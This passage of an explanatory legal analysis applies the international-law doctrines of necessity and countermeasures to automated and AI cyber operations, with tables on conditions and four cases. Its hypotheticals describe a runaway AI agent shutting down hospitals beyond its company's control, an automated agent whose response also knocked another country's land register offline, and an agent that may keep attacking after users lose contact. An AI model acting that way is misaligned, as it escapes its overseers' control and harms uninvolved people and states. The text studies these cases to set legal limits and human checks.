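Necessity can excuse an otherwise unlawful act even when nobody knows who caused the danger. The act must be the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril, and it must not seriously harm an essential interest of the states it affects or of the international community. Necessity does not require an earlier breach or the involvement of a hostile state.

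This makes necessity well suited to a runaway AI agent. Suppose a company can no longer control an agent that is shutting down hospitals in one country from a rented server in another, and the host government does not answer its emergency line. The first country could disable the server to save patients, even though the host government had done nothing wrong. It could not disable the server if blocking the server's traffic at the border would protect the patients, because disabling it would then not be the only way.

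Schmitt warns against assuming that every attack on critical infrastructure meets the test. The interest that depends on the infrastructure must be essential, even if the infrastructure itself is not, so an attack on a hospital's car park payment system would not justify damaging computers abroad. Theft of model weights would rarely qualify either, since the thief has usually taken the copy by the time anyone notices. Kurosaki likewise thinks that hidden poisoning is unlikely to meet the requirement of grave and imminent peril.

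### Can an automated system respond lawfully?

A state can avoid these problems by confining its AI to its own networks. Schmitt points out that a passive defence, such as a system that blocks hostile traffic, normally breaches neither sovereignty nor the non-intervention rule. The legal risk begins when a system automatically hacks back into a foreign network.

| Condition | Can an automated counter-operation meet it? |
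|---|---|
| Earlier breach by a state (countermeasures) | Only if the system can connect the attack to a state, and not just to a server |
| Lawful purpose (countermeasures) | Yes, if its users designed it to stop attacks and not to retaliate |
| Notice (countermeasures) | Not before an instant response, so its users must rely on the exception for urgent cases |
| Proportionality (countermeasures) | Only if it can predict the side effects well enough |
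| No force (countermeasures) | Yes, if its users can reliably prevent physical harm |
| Grave and imminent peril (necessity) | Possibly, for a narrow danger that its users defined in advance |
| No other way (necessity) | Only if it has checked that blocking the attack would not be enough |
| No serious harm to others' essential interests (necessity) | Only if it knows what else depends on the target |

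Identifying the responsible state is probably the hardest condition to meet in time. Suppose a system identifies the right state 95 per cent of the time and launches 200 countermeasures a year. On average, it will target the wrong state ten times a year, and its users will be responsible for any resulting violations even though the other 190 countermeasures targeted the right state.

The agent that shut down a hijacked server to protect a tax authority also took another country's land register offline. Its action would not qualify as a countermeasure, which requires an earlier breach by a state. Criminals carried out the attack, and the host state had not breached its duty of due diligence, since the agent acted within seconds, before anyone could tell that state about the attack. Necessity would not justify the action either if the authority could have blocked the server's traffic, or if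 losing the register seriously harmed an essential interest of the other country.

An automated countermeasure can also harm a state uninvolved in the dispute. In Schmitt's example, a response aimed at one state spreads to another and permanently disables computers there. The first state's breach does not excuse the damage to the second. Necessity might excuse it, but only if the response also met its stricter test.

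The injured state must also stop its countermeasures once the other state complies. An AI agent that its users can no longer contact might keep attacking after the dispute is over. To act lawfully, the injured state therefore needs a way to stop the agent, and it should prefer effects that can be undone, such as blocking access to a server instead of wiping it. In most cases, it is better to let AI block the attack and collect evidence, and to let officials decide whether to take countermeasures.

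### Four cases

The table covers cases in which the injured state can prove the facts and the operation is not an armed attack. In every case, the injured state may use retorsion against a state it holds politically responsible.

| Case | Non-intervention | Sovereignty | Due diligence | Main responses beyond retorsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intelligence service alters another state's vote count | Breach | Breach under the access and effects tests; no such rule on Britain's view | Possible breach by a third state that knew its servers were in use and did nothing | Demand reparation; countermeasures against the attacker |
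| An intelligence service silently copies a ministry's data | No breach, because nobody is coerced | Breach under the access test; usually not under the effects test | Depends on whether the theft violates the victim's rights | Countermeasures only if access alone is unlawful, at the victim's own risk |
| A company's agent breaks into a public service, with no state behind it | No breach | Usually no breach, because no state acted | Possible breach by the host state if it knew or should have known, the harm was serious and it did too little | Ask the host state to act; countermeasures if it breaches its duty; necessity in a grave emergency |
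| A state uses false personas to persuade voters | Usually no breach, unless the campaign stops people from voting or officials from running the election | Disputed; posting on a public platform involves no break-in, but the campaign might interfere with the election | Depends on whether the campaign violates the victim's rights | Expose the personas and enforce national election law; countermeasures only if the campaign breaches a rule |
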